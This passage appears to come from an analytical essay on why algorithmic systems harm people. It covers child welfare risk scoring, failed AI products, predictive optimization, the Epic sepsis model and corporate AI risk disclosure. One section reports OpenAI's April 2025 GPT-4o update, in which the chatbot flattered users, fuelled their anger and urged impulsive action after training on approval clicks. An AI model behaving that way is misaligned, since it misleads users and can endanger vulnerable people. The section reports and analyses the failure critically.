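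*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes participation as a ladder on which people must first be informed, then consent, and only then gain the capacity to shape the outcome. Allegheny County's meetings informed those who came. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county's Department of Human Services set consent aside on the grounds that the county already owned the data and screeners could already see them. A mother treated for addiction at a public clinic might reasonably reply that she had agreed to treatment and had never heard of a risk score.

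### Poverty as risk

Eubanks objects mainly that the tool treats parenting while poor as poor parenting. In a reply to the county on her website, Eubanks (2018) explains that the tool has data only on families who use public services. A couple who pay for their own therapist, nanny and private rehab clinic leave few traces in the county's records. She quotes a senior county official as telling her, "We definitely oversample the poor".

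The county answered that receiving public benefits lowers the score for 45 percent of families. Eubanks replied that benefits must then raise it for the other 55 percent. But the effect could be zero for some of those families. The county is also comparing a family on benefits with an otherwise similar family that isn't, while Eubanks is comparing a family with a thick file to one with no file.

The county's own figures give some support to her account. The county couldn't score about a tenth of reports because it knew too little about anyone in the household. Under the first version of the tool, it investigated 23 percent of reports without a score, compared with 41 percent overall. Having no record therefore seems to go with less scrutiny, though some of these families may have been newcomers rather than rich, and screeners may have had good reasons to worry less about people with no history.

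She had also asked the county for the weights the model gave each variable, and the county refused. By 2020 it offered them on request (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020).

Parents and child welfare workers elsewhere have made similar objections. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in the field. One mother described going on welfare after a partner left, and said, "Basically to survive, I get a stigma." Another participant, who had spent 31 years in the system, said the data were "measuring the system", because six past cases show six occasions when the agency failed to help.

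Their suggestions would have changed the tool's purpose as well as its details.

| Decision | Allegheny's choice | Suggestions from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Which neglect reports to investigate | Which families need money, childcare or housing |
| Outcome to predict | Removal from home and, at first, repeat reports | Families' strengths, or harm done by the agency |
| Data | Families' contact with public services, courts and jail | Also the conduct of caseworkers, reporters and foster homes |
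| Errors to avoid | Missing a child in danger | Drawing families into the system who don't belong there |

Most of the participants lived in New York or California, and only two knew much about predictive models, so their views may not match those of Allegheny's parents. Still, the workshops show that affected people ask different questions than the county's reviewers did.

### The case for the tool

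Before the launch, the county asked two ethicists, Dare and Gambrill, to review its plans. In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), they note that screeners already decide every day which families to investigate, and that these decisions reflect the screeners' own errors and prejudices. They argue that the tool should therefore be judged against the screeners. A more accurate tool would wrongly accuse fewer families and overlook fewer children in danger. They conclude that declining to use the most accurate predictor would itself raise "significant ethical issues".

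Dare and Gambrill take the problem of biased data seriously, but distinguish the Allegheny tool from predictive policing. If the police stop young black men because earlier officers did, the result is more stops. In Allegheny, a high score leads to a home visit, where a professional can discover that the family is fine or offer help if it isn't. They approve of the tool on the condition that the county trains its staff, keeps monitoring the tool, pays for effective services, and makes sure that its interventions are supportive and not punitive.

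The comparison with past practice does favour the tool. Without it, screeners dismissed a quarter of the children the model would have ranked as highest risk. Half of the highest-risk children they did investigate were in foster care within two years. They also investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, only one percent of which led to foster care.

The researchers compared the model's scores with hospital records to answer the objection that the model only predicts the agency's behaviour. Children who scored 20 were about 21 times as likely as those who scored 1 to need hospital care for a self-inflicted injury or suicide attempt (0.65 percent compared with 0.03 percent). Caseworkers don't decide who needs hospital care, so this is probably the county's best evidence that the score tracks real danger.

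Racial gaps narrowed as well. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a black child than one about a white child. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals. These results reflect both the scores and how screeners used them. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, but their comparison looks careful, and Stanford University's impact evaluation for the county also found a smaller racial gap in case openings.

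In its 2024 review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said the concerns about the tool voiced in the workshops "did not appear justified". It noted that the participants hadn't seen the evidence on racial gaps, which is a fair criticism. But its list of concerns includes the view that affected families should have more say in how agencies use such tools, and no finding about accuracy can show that this demand is unjustified.

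### What the dispute turns on

Much depends on whether an investigation helps or harms the family. If it is a friendly visit that may lead to useful services, a false positive does little harm, and Dare and Gambrill's contrast with policing is sound. But parents in the workshops described something closer to a police search. One said that investigators had stripped her child and gone through her cabinets. If this is common, the interventions don't meet the ethicists' own condition that they be supportive, and catching more high-risk families also means subjecting more of them to this treatment.

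How people interpret the racial figures also depends on how they regard an open case. According to the county's summary of the Stanford evaluation, the racial gap in case openings shrank mainly because the county opened more cases on white children. Someone who regards an open case as help will welcome that, while a parent who regards it as punishment will think the county is punishing more families.

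The two sides also disagree about which outcome should be used to measure the tool's accuracy. Rittenhouse and colleagues find that false positives and false negatives both fell, for black and white children alike, but they define errors by whether the child was later removed. If courts remove some children because their parents are poor, a model that predicts those removals perfectly will score well on this measure. The hospital data only partly address this concern, since self-injury is a small part of what the county means by neglect.

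More than one model may be about equally accurate. The ACLU's audit *The Devil is in the Details* treats the tool's design choices as policy decisions. It reports that the tool could label households with disabled residents as higher risk, and that the designers could have built it, or displayed its results, in less discriminatory ways with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The ACLU asked the county and the designers to comment on its analysis and received no response. Dare and Gambrill's principle rules out the less accurate options, but somebody still has to choose among the rest, and families have as good a claim as anyone to a say in that choice.

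The dispute over poverty is less about facts than it first appears. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that poverty is a cause of maltreatment, not just associated with it. To the county, this is a reason to expect that data on poor families' lives will help predict harm, while to the parents it is a reason to give poor families money. About one in ten neglect reports alleged that a child had no home or an inadequate one, a problem that an investigator's visit can't fix.

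Some participants wanted agencies to give families the money now spent on models. In Allegheny this wouldn't go far, because the tool's total development cost was about $100 per neglect report the county received in 2017. Their stronger argument is about what agencies spend on separating families. A caseworker from California said that a mother on welfare there got $300 to $400 a month for one or a few children, while foster parents in her county got at least $1,000. Even if Allegheny's tool beats unaided screeners, as the county claims, the parents may be right that screening is the wrong thing to improve.

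### Disagreement, and children who cannot take part

Affected people don't all agree. Of the 32 workshop participants who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. One supporter, a licensing official whom a child welfare agency had once investigated, thought models could reduce individual bias while larger reforms were under way. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites earlier research in which families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses. An administrator suggested replacing the label "high risk" with "high need", but others said they would dislike any label from a model.

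Children are harder to include, because the person with the most at stake in a neglect report may be too young to consult. Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18 and had only one former foster youth and one adoptee among their participants, which they acknowledge as a limitation. An adult whom the county left in a dangerous home as a child might well want it to investigate more. Dare and Gambrill similarly warn against responding to racial disparities in ways that abandon children who might be helped.

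Neither difficulty weakens the knowledge argument much. A designer can learn from parents that some people make malicious reports, even if the parents disagree with one another, and former foster children could describe what investigators tend to miss. Disagreement among participants is useful because the designer can learn from it where the tool will treat people differently.

The power argument is weakened more, because parents under suspicion have an obvious interest in less scrutiny. Giving them alone a veto over child protection would leave out the children it exists to protect. A body that also included former foster children and lawyers who represent children would be easier to defend, although its members would still have to guess what a toddler would want. The county has to guess too, and it also has its budget and reputation to consider.

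## Two rival views: the task cannot be done, or the organisation's aims cause the harm

According to the explanations so far, systems cause harm because the public doesn't know about them, nobody checks them, or the people they affect have no say. This implies that a county would do less harm if it published its model, hired a strict auditor and gave parents seats on the board. Two rival explanations suggest that these measures might not reduce harm. One is that many systems can't do the job they were bought for, so the county would be more open about a system that still didn't work. The other is that organisations leave out safeguards because safeguards get in the way of what they want, such as savings, speed or growth.

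### Products that do not work

As Raji and colleagues point out, even critics of AI often fail to ask whether it works. For example, audits of AI hiring tools mostly check whether the tool selects people from protected groups at a rate at least 80 percent of that for others. They rarely check whether it picks good workers, so a tool that chose applicants at random would pass most of these audits.

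Raji and colleagues studied how AI products fail by selecting, from more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository, 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself seemed to be at fault. Because they selected cases this way, they can't estimate what share of all failures are technological, but they can describe the different types. They sort the cases into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication.

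Some tasks are impossible because the data have no connection with what is being predicted, as with reading criminality from a face. Others are impossible in practice because nobody has the right data. Predicting crime would require an accurate record of where and when crimes happen, but police records include only the crimes that people report or officers notice. Whether a task is feasible can also depend on where it is attempted. American medical records are fragmented and organised around billing, and IBM used invented patients instead of real ones when it tried to build a system to recommend cancer treatments, some of which were unsafe. A developer in a country with better records might have succeeded.

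Engineering failures come from choices that a developer could have made differently. In 2014 the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain were paying others to take their English tests. ETS, the company that ran the tests, used voice recognition to look for stand-ins. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling visas. Experts later disagreed about whether the error rate was 1 percent or 30 percent. If those are shares of the invalid results, ETS wrongly accused between about 340 and 10,000 people.

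Idaho made a cruder mistake when it built a formula to set care budgets for disabled people. It had to throw out two thirds of its records because of errors, and it based the formula on the rest. The staff who heard appeals thought they had no authority to question the formula's results. Raji and colleagues count the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature, and so as an engineering failure, though people who blame weak oversight would cite the same case as evidence for their view.

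Other systems fail only once people start using them. In one year, Las Vegas police submitted unsuitable pictures in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which made false matches more likely. A language model in Google's search engine couldn't handle the word "not", so someone who asked what to do during a seizure got a list of things to avoid, presented as advice.

Failures of communication happen when a seller exaggerates or misdescribes a product. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition software, on its default setting, to compare photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots, and the software falsely matched 28 of the members. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence level of 95 or 99 percent. But its promotional material had used 80 or 85 percent, and at least one police customer didn't know it needed to change the default.

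Only the impossible tasks are a real alternative to the three explanations, because a competent reviewer could have caught most of the other failures. How much this alternative explains therefore depends on how many systems attempt impossible tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that one very common kind of system attempts a task that is nearly impossible.

### Predicting what one person will do

Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict something about an individual's future, then using that prediction to make a decision about them. The Allegheny tool is an example. Robodebt isn't, because it didn't use machine learning, and neither is a model that forecasts burglaries by street, because its predictions aren't about individuals.

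Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, identified 47 possible examples, and studied eight of them closely. One is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a hearing. The researchers found seven flaws that recur in these systems and that better engineering can't easily remove.

| Flaw | Why it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
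| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | The model learns who is at risk, not whom the intervention would help | Extra tutoring won't keep a student who is leaving because she is moving to another city |
| The model predicts the wrong thing | Developers have to use a measurable proxy | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Records cover other people or other conditions | A lender knows who repaid only among people it lent to |
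| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Much of what matters is unrecorded or hasn't happened yet | A formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | The groups have different base rates | Defendants who won't reoffend face different risks of a high score |
| A proper appeals process uses up the savings | Explaining and reviewing decisions takes staff time | None of the eight systems seems to offer adequate appeals |
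| People adapt to the score | A measure gets worse once people have a reason to game it | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given some patients less reason to look after theirs |

The flaw of unequal errors follows from arithmetic. A model might score two groups of 1,000 defendants, flagging 80 percent of those who will reoffend in each group. Half of the people it flags in each group do reoffend, so it seems to treat the groups equally. If 100 people in the first group will reoffend, the model flags 160 people, including 80 (9 percent) of the 900 who won't. If 200 people in the second group will reoffend, it flags 320, including 160 (20 percent) of the 800 who won't. Someone who won't reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second group. The developer can equalise those rates only by making the model unequal in some other way, and more data can't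 settle which inequality is worst.

Jon Kleinberg and other economists and computer scientists have argued that some policy problems require only prediction. To decide whether to take an umbrella, you only need to know how likely rain is, because taking one won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no policy problem that is really like this. A judge who sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely, and a lender who charges a risky borrower more makes it harder for her to repay.

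Their evidence that the flaws are universal is weaker than their arguments for each flaw. They checked eight systems for seven flaws, and 34 of the 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for one life insurance model. They say this is partly because some developers publish so little, which is plausible but doesn't prove that the flaws exist. They also cite the Dutch childcare scandal as a case of an algorithm wrongly accusing 30,000 parents, although officials and a harsh law caused much of that harm.

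Human decision-makers share several of these flaws. A call screener in Allegheny County who decides without a score is still guessing at a child's future from incomplete records. Wang and colleagues would answer that officials can at least discuss what fairness requires as they make decisions, and that agencies have options besides a model or a hunch. They could use a simple published rule, or hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery suits college places much better than child protection, because few people would want a county to choose at random which neglect reports to investigate.

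They want everyone to presume that such systems are illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, but they don't call for a ban. They provide 27 questions for the developer to answer. They are much less worried about low-stakes uses, such as a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday.

### When most of the flagged people are innocent

Even a model that avoided most of these flaws could be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 claims at the invented benefits office are wrong, and that the model again catches 80 percent of those and flags 10 percent of the rest. It flags 121 claims, of which 24 are wrong and 97 are correct, so 80 percent of the people it flags did nothing wrong.

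The model is more than six times as good as chance, since someone who picked 121 claims at random would find only three or four wrong ones. Its developer could truthfully advertise that it classifies 90 percent of claims correctly, but an official who approved every claim without reading it would be right 97 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore of little use to a buyer when the thing to be predicted is rare.

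For half of the flagged claims to be wrong, while still catching 24 wrong claims, the developer would have to cut the share of correct claims that the model flags from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. For 90 percent of the flagged claims to be wrong, the developer would have to cut that share to below 0.3 percent. Few models of human behaviour have an error rate anywhere near that low.

The 97 would be on the list even if the office published its code, its data and both error rates, an auditor confirmed the figures, and a panel of claimants approved the letter. These safeguards might still change what happens to people on the list. Most of the 97 may never notice if a clerk phones the employer before anyone stops a payment, but they could lose weeks of income if the office suspends payments first.

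A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If it is as accurate as the model and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, about 29 claims would fail both checks, and only ten of those would be correct. However, 11 of the 30 wrong claims would now get through. An official who looks at the same records as the model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the list of flagged claims will be nearly as inaccurate as before.

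### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can measure this problem better than benefits offices can, because they usually find out within days which patients were ill. One example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which offered them a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

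Researchers often judge such models by the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or 12 percent, involved sepsis. It found just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't treated promptly, the people it could have helped most.

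The gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's came largely from the choice of what to predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned, in part, to predict when doctors would suspect sepsis, which is of little use to doctors who already suspect it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

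Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse in the hospitals that would most want it to work. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

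In November 2022 Epic released a second version of that model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained on each hospital's own records, with a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, and it outperformed the old version at all four. The table shows how it did when set to catch 60 percent of cases.

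| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Visits without sepsis that set off an alert | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC and by far the fewest false alarms per healthy patient. Yet a smaller share of its flags were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With the old version, 7 to 14 percent of flags were right at the same setting. The new version's flags are right roughly twice as often, but it is still wrong for 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flags.

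The model's real performance could be somewhat worse. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered tests and antibiotics, and an alert may have prompted some of those orders. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

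Wang and colleagues use the first Epic model to illustrate the limits of prediction, but it is an odd example, because they argue that social outcomes are harder to predict than biological ones and sepsis is biological. A better definition and local training also improved the results a great deal, which suggests that much of the problem was poor engineering. This is consistent with Raji and colleagues, who classify the case as a failure to test the model properly before selling it. The remaining false alarms are better evidence for the base-rate argument, since even a model with an AUC of 0.92 produced four false alarms for every correct flag.

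A false alarm does much less harm here than in a fraud investigation. A nurse checks on a patient who is already in hospital, and nobody accuses the patient of anything. The main danger is that staff who keep answering false alarms will begin to ignore the real ones.

### How a useless system survives

If impossible tasks are the main cause of failure, a model's error rate should depend mostly on what it predicts and for whom, and hardly at all on how open or well supervised its deployer is. Agencies that have no contact with one another should also have the same problems when they attempt the same task. And good safeguards should usually lead someone to switch the system off, whereas the three explanations imply that it can more often be repaired. The Epic results support both sides. The share of correct flags was twice as high at one hospital as at another using the same model, but it also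 doubled when Epic redesigned the model.

People who blame opacity or weak oversight can reply that a useless system does little harm if someone tests it early. Epic's model was proprietary, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients. The Michigan results took about three years to appear, and Epic released its replacement the year after. TechTarget reports that when researchers at Northwell Health reviewed outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, they could include only 22 studies from more than seven years. Wang and colleagues themselves observe that many systems were shut down after researchers or journalists revealed how badly they performed.

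Wang and colleagues say that Epic stopped selling the old sepsis model in its one-size-fits-all form, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study was published. Some may have had good reason, because its AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four systems in the 2026 test. Others probably never checked its performance. Any hospital could have read the study, so opacity doesn't explain the model's continued use, but weak oversight might. The same is true of a facial recognition pilot at New York's transit authority, which Raji and colleagues say went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100 percent.

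The proposed remedies also closely resemble oversight. Raji and colleagues want the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to act against sellers who mislead buyers about what their products can do. The agency can do this without proving intent. Wang and colleagues want developers to justify a system before anyone uses it. Their main addition to the oversight view is that reviewers should ask more than whether a system is fair, since a hiring tool that chose candidates by coin toss would pass that test.

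The remaining disagreement is about whether the system is acceptable once a good reviewer has done everything possible. Supporters of the oversight view expect that it will be. If the base-rate argument is right, 97 of the 121 people will still be innocent, and the office must either use the list for something gentler than suspending payments or stop making it.

### What the organisation wants

Other critics think that many harmful systems work quite well for the organisations that run them. Suppose the office recovers $2,000 from each of the 24 wrong claims and spends $150 on investigating each of the 121. It takes in $48,000 and spends $18,150, so it reports a gain of nearly $30,000. These accounts include the cost of investigating the 97 honest people but not their unpaid rent. If the office had to pay each of them $500 in compensation, it would lose almost $19,000, and its managers would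 have a financial reason to reduce false positives.

On this view, safeguards are missing because of the organisation's aims. The office doesn't count successful appeals because nobody there needs the number, and it doesn't consult claimants because managers have already decided what to do. Adding a safeguard without changing the aims would achieve little, because managers would ignore it or find a way around it.

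The best-known statement of this view is Alston's (2019) UN report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, which drew on visits to the United States and Britain and about 60 submissions from governments, campaigners and academics. Alston found that governments present digital welfare systems as neutral improvements in efficiency but often introduce them alongside deep budget cuts, narrower eligibility and harsher penalties. The technology makes these political choices look like technical ones.

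Alston thinks the preoccupation with fraud shows what governments want. He found that they frequently overstate the amount of fraud, and he warns of a future in which they search poor people's records for the slightest irregularity while leaving the well-off alone. He also found "astonishingly little attention" to how the same technology could raise poor people's standard of living.

His report also explains how an aim can prevent safeguards from being introduced. In some countries, ministers or officials moved welfare online without any real policy debate because they regarded it as an administrative matter. People who don't think they are making a policy decision see no reason to consult the public about it. When governments do weigh costs and benefits, they usually count money and leave out dignity, privacy and choice.

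This description is persuasive, but it is weaker as proof of a cause. Budget cuts and digitisation often happen together, but we can't tell from this which governments would have harmed people anyway. Alston doesn't compare governments that digitised while cutting budgets with governments that digitised without cutting them. He acknowledges that his report dwells on the risks, explaining that the technology already has plenty of advocates. A press release quoted by Statewatch (2019) went further than the report, saying that the "real motives" are all too often to slash spending, monitor people and generate private profit.

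One of his own examples fits his argument badly. By late 2015 Ontario had spent C$290 million on a system for assessing welfare claims, and the province's auditor found errors in eligibility and payments involving about C$140 million. The system created a lot of extra work for caseworkers, and some reportedly used tricks to get people treated fairly. A government that only wanted to save money would hardly have chosen this. The system seems to have been a bad product that served nobody's aims, as Raji and colleagues would expect.

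The same facts sometimes fit both views. Indiana's governor persisted with a US$1.4 billion welfare automation contract although refusals of benefits rose by 54 percent. Raji and colleagues treat this as a case of exaggerated claims about what the technology could do. But if the state wanted to pay fewer people, the system worked as intended. The number of refusals can't settle which explanation is right, and neither can incident records, because they rarely show what an organisation wanted.

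### ChatGPT's agreeable April

Companies that run chatbots want people to like their products and keep using them. In April 2025, these seemingly harmless aims contributed to an embarrassing failure at OpenAI, whose chatbot, ChatGPT, had about 500 million weekly users.

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

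OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several measures, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a measure based on whether ChatGPT users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

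The company then reviewed the update before releasing it. The results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried it by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

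Managers released the update because its metrics were good, despite the testers' unease. OpenAI describes this decision as "the wrong call", and the programmer Willison (2025) considers it the biggest mistake of the episode. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

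The three common explanations fit this case poorly. OpenAI had informed reviewers and the authority to stop the release. The update was somewhat opaque, since OpenAI didn't announce it and gave too little detail in its release notes, but anyone could see the flattery by using the product. Users also had some influence, because their clicks helped cause the problem.

Defenders of participation would reply that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down has little to do with deciding how a company should use a system. The people who clicked were reacting to one answer, and nobody told them that their clicks might change how ChatGPT treated someone in distress. This seems right, but it means that an organisation can collect a great deal of feedback from affected people and still exclude them from its decisions.

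It is harder to say how far the company's aims were responsible. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither statement mentions revenue or growth, but a company explaining its own mistake has reason to leave them out. Managers may have wanted people to use ChatGPT more. They may also have believed that people who liked an answer had been helped by it, in which case their goal was good but the clicks were a poor measure of it. The episode does show that OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of popularity than to a warning from people whose job was to notice problems.

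### Can checks restrain a bad aim?

If an organisation's aims cause the harm, we would expect it to correct failures quickly when they hurt the organisation and slowly when they don't. OpenAI acted within days on a fault that made its product look ridiculous, while Robodebt, which promised savings, ran for years. But OpenAI's users could see the fault at once, and the company had the old version ready to restore. A fairer comparison would need two equally visible failures, one that harmed the organisation and one that benefited it.

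The aims view also predicts that changing an organisation's financial incentives would reduce harm even if outsiders learned nothing new. A government could test this by making some of its offices compensate every person they wrongly suspend, while the others change nothing. If the first group then flagged fewer honest people than the others, with the same model and the same secrecy, the incentive would explain the difference.

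Looking at whom the errors favour is a less useful test, because weak oversight alone can produce mistakes that all seem to serve the organisation. An agency that never intended to cheat anyone would still notice and fix the errors that cost it money, while errors that cost claimants money would pile up unless someone else was checking. Robodebt's mistakes mostly benefited the government, but that pattern alone does not establish its motives.

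People who blame opacity and weak oversight can reasonably reply that almost every public agency wants to save money and almost every company wants to grow, so these aims can't by themselves explain why some of them harm thousands of people and others don't. The officials behind Robodebt left the legal warning out of the cabinet proposal, which would have been pointless if nobody could have stopped them. Alston also gives secrecy a large role. He complains that governments and their contractors often conceal how risk scores work and what private companies do in welfare systems, and he wants the people who use these systems to help design them. He evidently thinks safeguards can help even before governments change their aims.

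But organisations differ in how strongly they pursue their aims, and they usually choose their own safeguards. An agency under intense pressure to save money will tend to pick a weak reviewer, or describe the system so vaguely that even a strong reviewer learns nothing. Weak oversight and bad outcomes would then occur together even if oversight itself had no effect. The most informative cases are therefore those where a court, a regulator or a legislature imposed safeguards on an organisation that didn't want them.

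OpenAI's case falls short of that standard because the company wrote its own new rules. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. These changes are sensible and address the actual mistake, but OpenAI's managers still decide whether a tester's doubts are serious enough to hold back a product that users like.

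## Does disclosure lead to correction?

If secrecy keeps faulty systems in use, harm should fall once outsiders can see the fault. People who blame an organisation's aims expect harm to fall only if someone can impose a cost, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of customers. Most scandals don't show which view is right, because exposure usually brings some cost. Better evidence comes from cases where a harm is public but costs the organisation little, or where a law requires disclosure but nobody enforces it.

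### What companies tell their investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires registered companies to describe their material risks in public filings, and investors can sue if the filings mislead them. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares.

This definition leaves out harm to other people unless it could affect the company's finances. Suppose a listed company built the fraud model for the invented benefits office. It would have to warn investors if losing the city's contract could seriously reduce its revenue. But it wouldn't have to mention the hospital cleaner's rent arrears unless she, or enough people like her, could make the company pay for them. Some economists think this is sufficient because harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines,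 lawsuits or lost sales. Supporters of "double materiality" want companies to report serious harm to others even if it never costs the company anything.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the harm comes back. It used 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in them. Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings from both before and after the incident.

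A language model sorted the incidents and the passages about AI in the filings into the 24 risk types of MIT's domain taxonomy. A human coder who checked samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages agreed closely with the model. For each incident, the researchers then checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next regular filing. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or afterwards.

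For 950 of the 1,901 incidents, or half, companies did not disclose the type of risk involved either before or after the incident. They disclosed it for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of social system harms, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Risk type never disclosed | Change over time |
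|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 33% | From 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26 |
| Discrimination or toxic content that demeans a group | 203 | 60% | From 85% before 2024 to 3% since |
| Social system harms | 169 | 98% | From 99% before 2024 to 96% since |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% | From 68% in 2022 to 26% in early 2026 |

A company that lists many AI risks will match many incidents by chance. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. On the shuffled data, companies would have warned of 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of social system harms. In the real data, they warned of 62 percent of system failures and 1 percent of social system harms, so chance doesn't explain the gap between the two.

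This pattern fits the aims view fairly well. People who suffer discrimination can complain or sue, but nobody in particular has a claim when the news gets worse for everyone. For 42 percent of fraud and scam incidents, companies never disclosed that type of risk. Many of these incidents involved fake advertisements on platforms that US law largely shields from liability for what others post. Even when companies warn that their systems may fail, they mostly describe the risk to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in MIT's category for AI safety, failures and limitations, companies named only themselves as victims in the relevant passages.

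The study shows when companies disclose risks but provides much less evidence on whether disclosure changes what they do. The evidence it does provide is discouraging. In 845 cases, the company had disclosed the risk type both before and after the incident. It left the passage unchanged in 378 of them and made only general edits in another 368. Companies reported the incident themselves in 33 of the 1,901 cases, or less than 2 percent. Tesla had warned of the risk type before 93 percent of its incidents, by far the highest share among the eight companies that disclosed most, but the incidents still happened. There might have been more without the warnings, though a sentence in an annual report seems unlikely to prevent a crash.

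Matching by risk type also favors the companies, because a general statement in a filing that a company's AI may produce inaccurate results counts as disclosing the risk behind any inaccurate answer from any of its products. Independent coders judged 89 of 94 sampled matches valid, but almost half of the valid ones relied on a general statement of this kind. Under this method, 50 percent of incidents count as disclosed, and a stricter match would lower that share. Accepting any mention of any harm from AI would raise it, but 26 percent of incidents would still count as undisclosed.

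The large improvement since 2022 may therefore mean less than it seems. Disclosure rose for many risk types at once after ChatGPT's release, which suggests companies began adding AI to their standard warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a precedent from cybersecurity, where companies that disclosed security risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. This link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose such risks regardless of how exposed they were.

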